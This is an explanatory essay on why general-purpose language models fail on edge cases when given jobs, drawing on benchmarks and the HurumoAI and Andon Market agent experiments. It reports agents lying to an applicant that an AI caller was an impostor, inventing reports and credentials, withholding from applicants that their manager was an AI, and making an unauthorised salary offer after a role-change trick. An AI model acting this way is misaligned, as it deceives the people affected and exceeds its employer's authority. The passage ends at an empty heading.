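# Why general-purpose language models fail on unusual cases when given an unfamiliar job

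## How a general-purpose model is put into a job

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that learns from a very large and varied collection of text and is then trained further to be a helpful assistant. The same model can draft letters, repair software and explain tax forms, because its makers do not build it for any one occupation. Since about 2025, companies and researchers have also been giving such models whole jobs, such as recruiter, job interviewer, office worker or shop manager, often with little more than a written description of the role.

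The models tend to do the ordinary parts of these jobs well but go wrong in situations that a trained person would handle without much thought. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on a series of simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with other language models playing the colleagues. The models passed 92.8% of the checks that they could meet alone with the material they had. They passed 69.7% of the checks where the right action depended on other people: whose approval they needed, what they could promise, and what they had to keep confidential. The emails and schedule changes were easy, so the difference must come from something else, possibly the way a model is put into a job.

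### From predicting text to assisting people

Training starts with pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, gives the objective in one line:

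$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of text, $x$ a document from it, $x_t$ the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ everything before that position, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. The objective is to make the text that people wrote as probable as possible, one token at a time, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes.

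The formula doesn't mention jobs or usefulness, but the model still learns a great deal because good prediction requires it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked multiplication, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned the method. Continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same post requires some grasp of what each wants and knows.

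On a subject like interviewing, the collection includes HR manuals, textbooks, legal guidance, advice columns, lists of sample questions with suggested answers, and long forum threads by people who did not get the job. A model can learn from these what an interview sounds like and which questions experts recommend. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who staffed a start-up with AI models in 2025, granted this in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), but he distinguished information about what an HR person does from thousands of hours of training to do it.

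The training text mostly lacks what people don't write down or publish. An experienced interviewer may suspect that an applicant has rehearsed an answer and change the next question, but write only "communicates well" in the notes. Local rules, such as which manager has to see a shortlist first, are kept in internal files or never written down. It may take a year for the firm to find out whether the person it hired worked out, and that information goes into a confidential personnel file. The firm never learns how the applicants it turned down would have done.

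There is some evidence of how much people rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how they use but seldom write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including which papers a conference accepted and which stories editors put on a homepage. They compared predictors that used only criteria a program could check or a person could put into words with predictors that also learned directly from the texts and judgments. Criteria in words or code accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but for only 61% to 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. The researchers call the remainder a gap and do not claim to have shown that tacit knowledge accounts for it. Hiring was not among the seven fields, but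 if judging applicants is anything like judging papers, a complete library of interviewing manuals would leave out a fair part of what good interviewers go by.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through assistant training. They first train it on example requests with good responses, using the same objective as in pretraining but counting only the response tokens. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

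In *Persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the outcome as a character. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain, for instance, why OpenAI's o3 model sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, which a human programmer might truthfully say. They are confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or that it will hold for models with longer and heavier assistant training.

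### The role prompt, tools and memory

Putting a general-purpose model into a job consists mainly of writing a role prompt, a set of instructions that describes the job and how the model should behave in it. The software places these instructions before the rest of the text the model reads. They don't change the numbers set in training, so the model acting as head of HR is the same one that was explaining tax forms a moment earlier. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, describes the result as a token predictor pretending to be an AI assistant that is pretending to be the person in the job. In Greenberg's experience, the assistant and the token predictor begin to show through if the conversation is long enough.

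Role prompts range from a sentence to many pages. A short prompt leaves gaps, which the model fills with plausible assumptions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists too little information about the role or its setting as one cause of failure. Even when the prompt is clear, the model can follow a request that conflicts with it. In one of the paper's examples, a car dealership's sales bot carries out unrelated research because a customer asks for it.

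A model given only a prompt can only produce text. It becomes an agent when it can take actions over many steps, using tools such as email, a phone line or a payment card. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that selects what the model reads, runs its tools, stores its memory and recovers from errors. The harness combines the role prompt, recent messages and stored notes into one text. The model reads the text and proposes an action, such as an email to an applicant. The harness sends the email, adds the result to the text, and the process repeats. At each step, all the information the model has comes from its training or from that text.

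Memory is therefore much cruder than the word suggests. At Ratliff's start-up, each agent's memory was a running document of everything that had happened to it. One grew to about 300 pages, and Ratliff could not tell which parts the software fetched for a given conversation. The document also kept claims the agent had made up, including a university degree, which the agent then repeated as fact. Agents also need software to start and stop them. Ratliff's agents did nothing until an email, a message or a calendar alert triggered them, and once several were in a chat together, they kept answering one another until the account ran out of credit.

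Xu and colleagues also distinguish work by its openness, or how much of the relevant information, rules and interfaces the agent must discover during the work rather than being told beforehand. A request to convert a spreadsheet is nearly closed, but a job is usually open because no one who writes a role prompt can list everything that will come up.

### Why rare cases decide reliability

An edge case is a rare or unplanned situation in a job where neither the instructions nor the usual pattern determines what to do. For example, an applicant might mention halfway through an interview that the hiring manager is his brother-in-law. Each edge case is unlikely, but there are so many that a person in a job meets them all the time.

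A small calculation shows how much they matter. The figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose an agent answers phone calls from job applicants. Of these calls 95% are ordinary, and the agent handles 99% of them correctly. The other 5% are unusual, and it handles 60% of those correctly. The chance that any one call goes right is

$$0.95\times 0.99+0.05\times 0.60=0.9705$$

or 97.05%, which sounds quite good. But the chance that 20 calls in a row all go right is $0.9705^{20}$, only about 55%. Roughly two-thirds of the errors come from the one call in twenty that is unusual.

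If the agent's success rate on unusual calls rises from 60% to 90% and nothing else changes, each call succeeds 98.55% of the time and the run of 20 succeeds about 75% of the time. Making the agent perfect on ordinary calls instead, with unusual ones still at 60%, would raise the run's success rate to only about 67%. An employer who tests the agent on typical calls would see almost none of the gain from better handling of unusual ones.

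The calculation assumes that each call succeeds or fails independently, which may not be true in real work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, including IT and HR support. (They repeated the same task 20 times, whereas the example above has 20 different calls.) Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and got 47.53% of the tasks right all 20 times. If every attempt had been independent with a 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of tasks. Instead, its failures were concentrated in slightly more than half of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so chance affected its results on most tasks. The two patterns call for different precautions, because an employer can keep a model away from a known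 set of hard tasks, but that doesn't prevent chance failures spread across most of the work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average scores hide this difference. They also hide how severe failures are, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The paper draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated, whether it copes with small disturbances, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

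A trained person escalates many edge cases, which means stopping and handing the decision to someone with the authority or knowledge to make it. Being able to tell when one is likely to fail is therefore especially important for these cases. The agent in the calculation could be wrong on 40% of unusual calls and still do little harm if it recognised those calls and transferred them, but recognising them may be the hard part. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that did not know two unwritten conventions of the project it was working on. The agent submitted tidy code that failed every test, and its recorded reasoning shows no point at which it looked for the conventions or noticed that anything was missing. Nothing in the files it could see suggested there was anything to ask about.

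### What a competent worker takes into account

Contextual awareness is knowing the facts about a situation that a competent worker takes into account without being told. For work like HR, it helps to divide this awareness into six kinds.

| Kind of awareness | An everyday HR example |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the task | A manager asks for a shortlist of five, but only three applicants can do the work. The recruiter sends three and explains why, because the point of the list is to find someone to hire. |
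| Who has authority | An applicant asks for more than the advertised pay. The recruiter passes the request on, since only the finance director can agree to it. |
| One's own past commitments | The recruiter promised an answer by Thursday. The decision is late, so on Thursday she writes to say so. |
| The physical and social setting | An applicant on a video call is whispering from her present employer's office. The interviewer offers another time. |
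| Unwritten and legal rules | An applicant mentions that she is pregnant. The interviewer congratulates her, asks nothing further about it and gives it no weight in the decision. |
| What the other person knows | An employee has applied for a post in another department and has not told her manager. The HR officer has lunch with that manager and does not bring it up. |

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty, which remains when the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are all given, from its organizational difficulty, which comes from having to find or obtain them. In the paper's HR example, someone has to determine after a merger the service date of a group of employees, the date from which their length of employment counts. The arithmetic is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside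 consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and there is a deadline.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rarely cover organizational difficulties. Barres and colleagues used a language model to read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 23% claimed to cover any. The share is rising and reached a third for benchmarks from 2026. Benchmarks that include authority usually present it as a written policy, and almost none involve working with colleagues. We therefore can't tell from a model's excellent scores how it would handle most rows of the table above.

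CoworkerBench is an attempt to fill that gap, and one of its workdays gives an example of a lapse. An agent works as programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent, running on the strongest model in the test, updates the listings and tells everyone who needs to know. But it also offers an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has approved one, and the advertiser replies as if the slot were available. The agent made this mistake in two of its three attempts at this workday.

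Models did worst on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, where they passed 61.3% of the relevant checks. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four trial models had failed, so the percentages do not describe performance on office work in general. They also gave professionals the same jobs, and the average model did about as well as the professionals on discretion and fairness. The test was hardly fair to the professionals, who were new to the simulated company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed. Even so, their results suggest that some of the models' apparent failings may come from being new to the job.

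### Four explanations

Suppose an applicant on the phone asks a recruiting agent for 10% more than the advertised salary, and the agent agrees without having the authority to do so. Ezell and colleagues would call this a cognitive error, their term for a visible lapse in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. In their scheme, such errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they have earlier causes in the system (its training, role prompt and software) or in the context (the task, tools and information). For a general-purpose model in an unfamiliar job, four of these earlier causes are worth distinguishing.

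The agent may have failed because nobody told it that only the finance director can exceed the pay band, a rule that a temp might also not have been told on her first morning. If missing information explains the failure, the same model would have answered correctly had it been given the rule. Companies that sell agents take this possibility seriously. When OpenAI introduced Frontier, its platform for managing agents, it said it had started from how companies take on people, which includes teaching them institutional knowledge and internal language. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) that the product connects a firm's databases, customer records and ticketing tools so that agents can follow how that firm works.

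Another possible explanation is that the agent had the rule in its files but, for lack of practice, did not recognize that it applied. A recruiter who has had to withdraw an offer hears later questions about salary differently. If so, the model needs role training, which means doing this particular job many times and being corrected by the results of its own actions. Greenberg and Ratliff compare this to self-driving cars, which learned to handle the many rare events on the road only after enormous amounts of driving data and billions of dollars. No one has spent anything like that on teaching a model to be an HR representative. If this explanation is right, more written guidance should help only up to a point.

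The agent's yes could also come from assistant habits. Assistant training rewards a model for satisfying whoever it is talking to, which on this call is the applicant, but the agent's duty is to the employer. Models can become too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and the company suspected the cause was changes meant to make better use of user feedback. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that agents facing the public would give away proprietary information unless their prompts forbade it, and would warm to a stranger who claimed to remember a trip they had taken together. If assistant habits cause the errors, agents should mostly err by promising, sharing and agreeing too much. CoworkerBench results hint at this pattern, since giving models more time to reason cut their failures to act by 30% but their failures to hold back by only 10%.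 Missing practice might also produce this pattern if holding back is harder to learn from text than acting.

Finally, the failure may come from weak software around the model. Perhaps the pay rule was on page 200 of a memory document and the search did not return it, or the agent had no way to put a caller on hold and ask someone. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that usually gives good personalized advice but gives generic answers whenever a limit on database requests keeps it from reading the order history, which makes it seem ignorant to the customer. Changing the software while keeping the same model tests for this cause.

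These causes can overlap. If an agent read a rule on Monday and could not retrieve it on Thursday, the failure involves both missing information and weak software. Ezell and colleagues have the same difficulty separating system from context, and they advise filing a cause under whichever category best points to a repair.

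## An AI head of HR interviews applicants at a start-up staffed by agents

Evan Ratliff built HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents, in the summer of 2025 for the second season of his podcast Shell Game. He told the podcast Practical AI that he wanted to explore the idea, popular among AI executives, that one person with a staff of agents could soon run a billion-dollar company. HurumoAI made an app called Sloth Surf, which wastes time on the internet on its users' behalf. It also hired a human intern, and its head of HR, an agent called Jennifer, interviewed the applicants.

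Ratliff recorded nearly everything, so we can follow the agents' mistakes almost word by word. But HurumoAI is one journalist's project, edited into a funny show, and he has not published the full prompts. Ratliff himself warns that nobody can tell how much of the behaviour in other people's agent experiments is staged without seeing the prompt. His recordings are good evidence that a failure can happen, but we can't infer much from them about how often it does.

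### How Ratliff built the staff

Ratliff and his technical adviser Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, set up five agents. Kyle Law was chief executive, Megan Flores ran marketing and sales, Ash Roy ran technology, Jennifer ran HR, and Tyler was a sales associate, though he had nothing to sell. The agents ran on Lindy, a commercial platform for AI assistants. When an email arrives, the platform passes it to a language model, which decides whether to reply. If the reply needs a spreadsheet, the model uses a tool to make one, then writes the message and attaches the spreadsheet. Ratliff could pick a different model for each step, and he sometimes used a cheap one to sort email and a stronger one, usually a recent version of Claude, to write the answers.

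The first role prompts were short. Kyle's prompt was little more than a note that Kyle was thinking of founding a tech company and liked to get up early, exercise and start work. Ratliff then phoned the agent, asked about its background and let it invent the rest. The agent's memory document recorded each conversation and fed it back into later ones, so the remark about early rising became a catchphrase, "rise and grind", and Kyle began to mention its hard work constantly.

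For interviews, a video service called Tavus gave Jennifer the appearance of a woman in a yellow sweater on a grey couch. The avatar could hold a live conversation and comment on what the applicant's camera showed. Live video was expensive, so Ratliff opened a video room only five minutes before each interview and kept it open for half an hour.

Jennifer did most of the hiring paperwork. It wrote the job description with Megan and searched the web to set the pay at $18 to $25 an hour for a two-month, part-time job. The job site Indeed suspended the company's account, so Ratliff posted the listing on LinkedIn himself, and about 300 people applied in less than 48 hours. LinkedIn's filter rejected everyone outside the United States, and Jennifer summarised the remaining 180 résumés in a spreadsheet. Ratliff himself chose the couple of dozen people to interview, and later the intern, because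 the law on AI in hiring was unsettled. Jennifer emailed the chosen applicants to arrange interview times. In Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), Ratliff calls the agents "almost disturbingly good" at this sort of work.

### The practice interview

Before Jennifer met any applicants, Ratliff posed as one and tried to confuse the agent. Shell Game's *Keep 'Em Coming* (2025) includes the recording. He began by falsely saying that he had just graduated from Tufts University, and Jennifer congratulated him. It's hard to fault the agent for this, since a human interviewer would probably have believed him too and checked the degree later.

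Ratliff then asked whether Jennifer was an AI. The agent said it was there to discuss the internship and asked how he felt about working alongside AI agents. He said he would rather work with humans, and Jennifer assured him that most of his interactions would be with humans. Its prompt included an explicit instruction not to claim that the intern would work with any humans. When he raised the subject again, it corrected itself, saying it might have misspoken.

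Next he tried the old trick of telling a chatbot that its role has changed. He hardly expected it to work. Jennifer said it was happy to take on a new role and asked which one. He made it the applicant and himself the interviewer, and it began explaining why it wanted the internship. Then he told it that it was a chief executive offering him the job at $200,000 a year, and it made the offer.

Ratliff puts that at around ten times the real pay. The contract he later signed with the intern was for 20 hours a week. At the advertised rate, that comes to between $18,720 and $26,000 a year, so the offer was eight to eleven times that amount. He doubted the offer would bind the company, but it would have caused him a big problem if a real applicant had it on video.

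Jennifer did not agree to everything. When Ratliff asked for $300,000, it said it would have to talk to the finance team and asked what skills could justify such a salary. He said he was very good at manipulating AI agents, and it called this a bit concerning. Another change of role led it to recite pop lyrics. Partway through, it spoke a phrase about Ratliff's headphones and contemplative expression that sounded like a stage direction. The video software had probably inserted a written description of the camera image, which the model read aloud instead of just using it as context.

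The salary offer is the best evidence of the cause. When Jennifer offered $200,000, she remarked that it was above the initial range, so she had the relevant fact and made the offer anyway. She also had an instruction about human colleagues and contradicted it. Of the four explanations for such failures, missing information fits these two errors worst.

### Why the role gave way

Before each of Jennifer's replies, the model reads the role prompt, $r$, followed by the conversation so far, $c$, and it produces a reply $y$ with probability

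$$P_\theta(y \mid r, c)$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the numbers set in training. Nothing in this expression ranks $r$ above $c$. Developers mark the role prompt as coming from whoever runs the agent, and they train models to give it priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, and something in the conversation can outweigh it. A human head of HR has a contract and a boss, and an applicant who announces that she is now the chief executive changes neither. Jennifer's whole position in the company was a passage near the top of a text, and Ratliff had added a newer passage on the same subject.

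Assistant training probably made the model more likely to follow the newer passage. In an ordinary chat, users are entitled to change the model's task, for example from tutoring French to planning a trip. Applicants have no such right, but their requests look much the same. Ratliff found the same readiness to comply in other work. He told Clearer Thinking that when someone emailed the company with a product suggestion, an agent with the necessary access would carry it out without considering whether it was a good idea. In a shop, an agent with this habit can give discounts to customers simply because they ask.

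Bohacek adds that the people who grade answers during training like practical, affirming ones, and that developers accept an agent making more things up if it satisfies users. That would help explain the claim about human colleagues, since an applicant who preferred humans would have wanted to hear it.

If Jennifer were only going along with the other person, it should also have agreed to $300,000. Its refusal may have come from pretraining, since chief executives in stories and business books who have just named a salary tend to resist a higher one. If so, the agent played its new role fairly well, and its mistake was accepting the role at all.

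HurumoAI's agents later did better. Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* (2026) reports that after the podcast came out, strangers emailed Kyle to try to make it drop its instructions, and failed. Mat Honan, the editor in chief of MIT Technology Review and a friend of Ratliff's, wrote to Kyle about a possible acquisition and asked it to keep some information from Ratliff. Kyle refused and told Ratliff. When Honan sent Megan a bogus trademark complaint, Megan didn't reply and asked Kyle what to do, much as a careful employee would have.

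Yet Kyle still reminisced with a stranger about a shopping-cart adventure that never happened, and promised to call someone who wrote to it posing as its mother. Kyle may have gone along with these messages because a false memory looks like any other friendly email, whereas an order to abandon its instructions is fairly easy to recognise and developers train models to resist it. The comparison is loose, because Ratliff often switched models and revised prompts, and Kyle was answering these people in writing rather than live on video.

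### The real interviews

Eleven of the people Ratliff had picked agreed to let the company record them for a podcast, and the interviews began in September 2025. He couldn't watch live, so he downloaded each recording afterwards.

Several calls failed at the start. One applicant never turned on the camera and left on seeing Jennifer. Another said hello, and Jennifer apparently took the greeting for a goodbye and said the interview was wrapping up. The applicant looked puzzled for 30 seconds and hung up, and Jennifer kept looking into the camera for the rest of the half hour. In another call, Jennifer did not begin the interview, and the two stared at each other for two minutes. The applicant then waved, asked whether Jennifer could see him, and left after Jennifer replied.

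After the mistaken goodbye, Ratliff added a line to the prompt telling Jennifer to treat anything an applicant said at the beginning as a greeting. A human recruiter wouldn't have needed that instruction, and Ratliff could hardly have thought of it in advance. He says agents tend to behave erratically when the prompt hasn't prepared them for an edge case. Each added instruction covers only the case that prompted it, and new applicants keep bringing others.

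About six interviews went more or less as planned. Jennifer asked about the applicants' backgrounds, their reasons for applying and their ideas for promoting the company. It usually opened with a compliment on something in the picture, such as a tapestry, a gaming chair or some posters, and Ratliff came to like these compliments. It also praised one applicant's braids and gold jewellery. Many human interviewers learn not to comment on an applicant's looks, but the agent seems to have treated them like anything else in the picture. In one interview it asked how the applicant felt about working with AI agents, then asked again about five minutes later. It also told someone that several interns had gone on to full-time positions, although HurumoAI had never had an intern.

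Jennifer never managed to end a call, at least partly because the surrounding software gave the agents no way to hang up in video meetings. Bohacek couldn't find a fix. The agents could hang up on the phone, and in Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026), Megan does so before the new intern has finished talking.

But the software doesn't account for what Jennifer said while it was stuck on a call. When one applicant asked whether to leave, Jennifer said no, they were still discussing the internship. The applicant replied that this had seemed like the end, and Jennifer then agreed that it had covered all its questions. A human interviewer knows whether she has asked all her questions, but Jennifer's answer appeared to depend on what the applicant had said last.

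The applicants were very patient. Ratliff had worried that somebody would curse at Jennifer or try to take over its role, but nobody did. He wondered whether the agent was pleasant to talk to, or whether young people were already resigned to AI interviewers or wanted a job in the industry. People who want a job and know that the employer is recording them have good reason to be polite. Those with the strongest objections had probably already dropped out, since only about a quarter of the people Ratliff had picked completed a full interview.

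We also can't tell from these interviews whether Jennifer was good at finding a suitable intern. Ratliff watched the recordings and thought everyone would do fine. He chose a recent graduate called Julia because she seemed curious about the agents and comfortable with them.

### The chief executive phones an applicant

One applicant did complain, but her complaint was about Kyle. Besides applying on LinkedIn, she had looked up the company's website and written to its executives. Ash and Megan handled this properly, and Ash asked Jennifer how to proceed. But Kyle replied on a Sunday that she was a great fit for the role and arranged to interview her at 11 the next morning.

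At 9:30 that night, Kyle phoned her, though no one had asked it to. She asked whether the interview was still the next day. Kyle said it was, then started the interview on the same call. The call soon cut off because Ratliff had left a 60-second limit on Kyle's calls after a test.

The applicant emailed to ask whether Kyle knew about the call. She said she hadn't enjoyed being interviewed by an AI and hoped to speak to a human in the morning. Kyle answered that the caller had been an impostor and promised her a conversation with a human. Seconds later, Kyle told the whole company what had happened. Ratliff panicked and had Kyle write to her again to admit the truth, apologise and cancel the interview.

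Missing instructions explain some of this. Ratliff had prepared Jennifer carefully for emails from applicants but had given Kyle no instructions for them. Kyle's prompt also didn't specify whether Kyle was a human or an AI, and its memory was full of entries about its life as Kyle Law, so a denial was consistent with the text it had. The record of the call may not have reached its memory yet. But Ratliff mentions no special instructions for Ash or Megan either, and they ran on the same underlying model. He suspects that Kyle was playing an aggressive start-up boss who always knows what to do, but he admits that he can't prove it. There was only one such incident, so it could also have been chance.

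Ratliff says that a human with any experience would never even think of phoning an applicant on a Sunday night to hold Monday's interview. A person would have needed no rule against it, and none of the agents' prompts could plausibly have contained one.

### Starting, stopping and remembering

Ratliff never found out what made Kyle phone. To make his agents less dependent on him, Ratliff had recently created calendar entries that told them to check in with one another. Kyle had just put the interview in the calendar, which might have triggered the call, but the call came at the wrong hour. The check-in entries made the agents more active, but they also led to calls like one in which Ash reported on user tests that had never taken place and praised a colleague who did not exist.

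Getting agents to stop was harder. Ratliff once asked in the company's group chat what everyone had done at the weekend. Most of the agents claimed to have gone hiking, and he joked that this sounded like a company off-site. When he came back, they had exchanged hundreds of messages planning one. He told them to stop, but his message triggered more replies. They stopped only when his $30-a-month plan ran out of credit.

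This is less surprising given how quickly replies can multiply. Suppose that each of five agents answers every message it sees from others. A message from Ratliff brings five replies. Each of those brings four more from the other agents, making 20, then 80, then 320. After four rounds the chat holds 425 replies, and the rule never tells the agents to stop. The real agents did not reply this regularly. But people in a group chat stop when they get bored or notice that the matter is settled, while an agent needs an explicit stop condition. Ratliff began telling each agent to contribute only once or twice to a conversation, which would limit five agents to ten messages.

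Triggers have another weakness, which appeared after Julia started work in October. She told Megan, now her supervisor, that she would send her first work by Monday, but nothing came. Megan did nothing until Ratliff stepped in on Thursday, because an email that fails to arrive doesn't trigger anything. A human manager would have remembered the date or at least written it down, but Megan needed someone to schedule a reminder.

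Megan's memory caused trouble from the first day. When Julia called back after Megan had hung up on her, Megan asked whether she had any ideas for social media, which they had just discussed for about fifteen minutes, because the record of the first call had not yet reached its memory document. Julia later missed two scheduled calls, and the work she said she had sent never arrived, so Ratliff decided to dismiss her, and Megan did so by voicemail. Two weeks later Megan messaged her about a meeting the next day. Julia replied that Megan had fired her, and Megan denied it. Ratliff had to switch off Megan's replies and tell it what to write.

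Ratliff acknowledges that a chronological document was a poor design for a memory, and he thinks an organised database would have worked better. By February 2026 he described the whole system as almost obsolete. Better software may well have fixed much of the forgetting since then, but a perfect record of Jennifer's instructions would not have prevented the $200,000 offer.

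## An AI store manager hires staff and recommends a dismissal

In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Luna hired the staff, managed them for several months and then recommended dismissing one. This was a larger job than Jennifer's at HurumoAI, which was only to interview applicants for Ratliff to choose among. Luna had to keep to schedules, promises and rules from week to week, including rules it had written itself.

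Journalists and customers have visited the shop and phoned Luna, so we don't depend on one person's recordings. But most of the detail comes from Andon Labs, which decides what to release and gains from the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) could see no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up, and admitted that reporting on it helped the marketing.

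### The shop and its manager

The shop, Andon Market, opened in April in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the lab leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and an internet connection. Luna's instructions were to open a shop there and run it profitably. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. Customers talk to it on a wired telephone on the counter.

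Luna first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and a faster but weaker model for speech, presumably to keep callers from waiting. The lab has since changed the text model at least twice. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8 as Luna's model at the time of the dismissal, although The Next Web still gives Sonnet 4.6. In December, a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's tablet. Luna's mistakes in April and July may therefore come from different models doing the same job.

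Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab as saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and adding "for now".

Within those limits, Luna had a lot of freedom. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from 13 days into the experiment, Luna said it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to employees' schedules without asking anyone. When a checkout tool broke, it reported the fault to the people above it, as an employer would want. When someone asked whether it could fire employees, it said it technically could, but would first work with anyone who was performing poorly.

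### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed. The advert offered few benefits, but more than 100 people applied. Some were computer science students who were curious about working for an AI, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience. Any guide to hiring shop staff would suggest this criterion, but it may not have been the best one for this shop, where the staff had to cope with unreliable software and a manager they could reach only by message or phone. At HurumoAI, Ratliff instead picked an intern who seemed curious about the agents, and she didn't work out, so it's hard to say whether Luna or Ratliff judged better.

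Luna interviewed about 20 applicants by phone for 5 to 15 minutes each, a total of roughly 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours of conversation for the entire staff. Luna did most of the talking, so even in the longest calls an applicant spoke for less than seven and a half minutes. It offered some of them a job on the spot.

Shops do sometimes hire people this quickly, and a short call with an AI isn't necessarily a bad interview. In an experiment with 70,000 applicants, an AI interviewer did better than human recruiters. But Luna did most of the talking in the calls, which shows a lack of awareness that an interview is for finding out about the applicant. The speech model was probably responsible for much of this. It was the weaker of Luna's two models, yet it handled all the interviews, the part of the hiring that most needed judgement. Claw Times, retelling a report by NBC News, adds that the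 voice system was so unreliable that Andon Labs moved critical decisions to text.

Luna also set the pay. SUCCESS reports that the women Luna hired got $2 an hour less than the man. With so few employees, the gap could have many causes, such as differences in experience. But LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a summary of research Andon Labs published in August, says the lab's agents raised their pay offers when people asked. A manager that does this will pay unequal wages for equal work if only some applicants ask. An experienced HR manager knows this risk, and equal pay law gives her a reason to set a rate for the post before the first interview.

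### What the applicants did not know

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. According to The Next Web, it explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because this would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

Luna's explanation correctly describes what applicants would assume and how they would react to the truth. This shows one of the six kinds of contextual awareness, knowing what the other person knows. But if a fact would put off good applicants, they would want to know it before they apply, so a careful recruiter would tell them. Luna instead treated their likely reaction as a reason to keep quiet. Its answer missed an unwritten rule about dealing fairly with applicants.

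Answering honestly when asked is better than what Kyle did at HurumoAI, when it told an applicant that an impostor had phoned her. But the policy only protects people who already suspect that the manager is an AI, and few applicants for a gift shop job would think to ask. SUCCESS argues that employers who use AI to judge or monitor staff have to tell them before they take the job, since people who find out afterwards are much less accepting of it.

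Luna defended this choice in a considered answer, so neither the voice system nor the memory explains it. The model seems to have put the employer's interest in a large pool of applicants above the applicants' interest in knowing that their interviewer was an AI. That is odd if we expect assistant habits to make a model side with whoever it is talking to. Perhaps the habit mainly affects how a model responds to requests, and applicants who didn't know about the AI had no reason to ask. Andon Labs could easily have prevented this failure by adding one sentence about disclosure to the role prompt.

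### A lost rota and an invented tea

Soon after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Accounts differ on the day, but The Next Web reports that it was the day after the opening, and that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, found the timing ironic because the shop most needed to be prepared then. In April, Luna also apologised for scheduling nobody for three days, which may have been the same lapse.

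Luna lost track of its rota, which is a set of commitments a manager has made to the staff and the customers. The failure was more in Luna's memory than in the model. Once Luna noticed it had no rota, writing to everybody was reasonable, and a human manager whose laptop had died might have done the same.

Luna's false claim about tea is a clearer case of a bad voice system. When NBC News interviewed Luna by phone before the opening, Luna explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea and how well the tea suited the shop, although Andon Market doesn't sell tea. Minutes after the call, according to Moneywise, Luna emailed the journalists: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." It added that it tended to make up plausible details under the pressure of a conversation.

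This comes close to an experiment, because Luna answered the same question twice within minutes, wrongly in speech and correctly in writing. The facts about the stock must have been available, so Luna was unaware of what it had and hadn't ordered because the speech model answered without checking. If the text model wrote the email, as the set-up suggests, then it was apologising for another model's answer, and its remark about conversational pressure was a guess, though quite a good one, about why that model made the mistake.

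A better speech model would probably have prevented the error about tea, but the voice system can't explain all of Luna's inventions. Luna also told NBC News that it handled the full business, including signing the lease, but a person had to sign the lease in front of a notary. Claw Times attributes this claim to the text system. In ordinary writing, people who open shops do sign leases, so the claim fits the role of shop owner well, just as a university degree fitted the role of a start-up executive at HurumoAI.

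### Orders, payments and the physical shop

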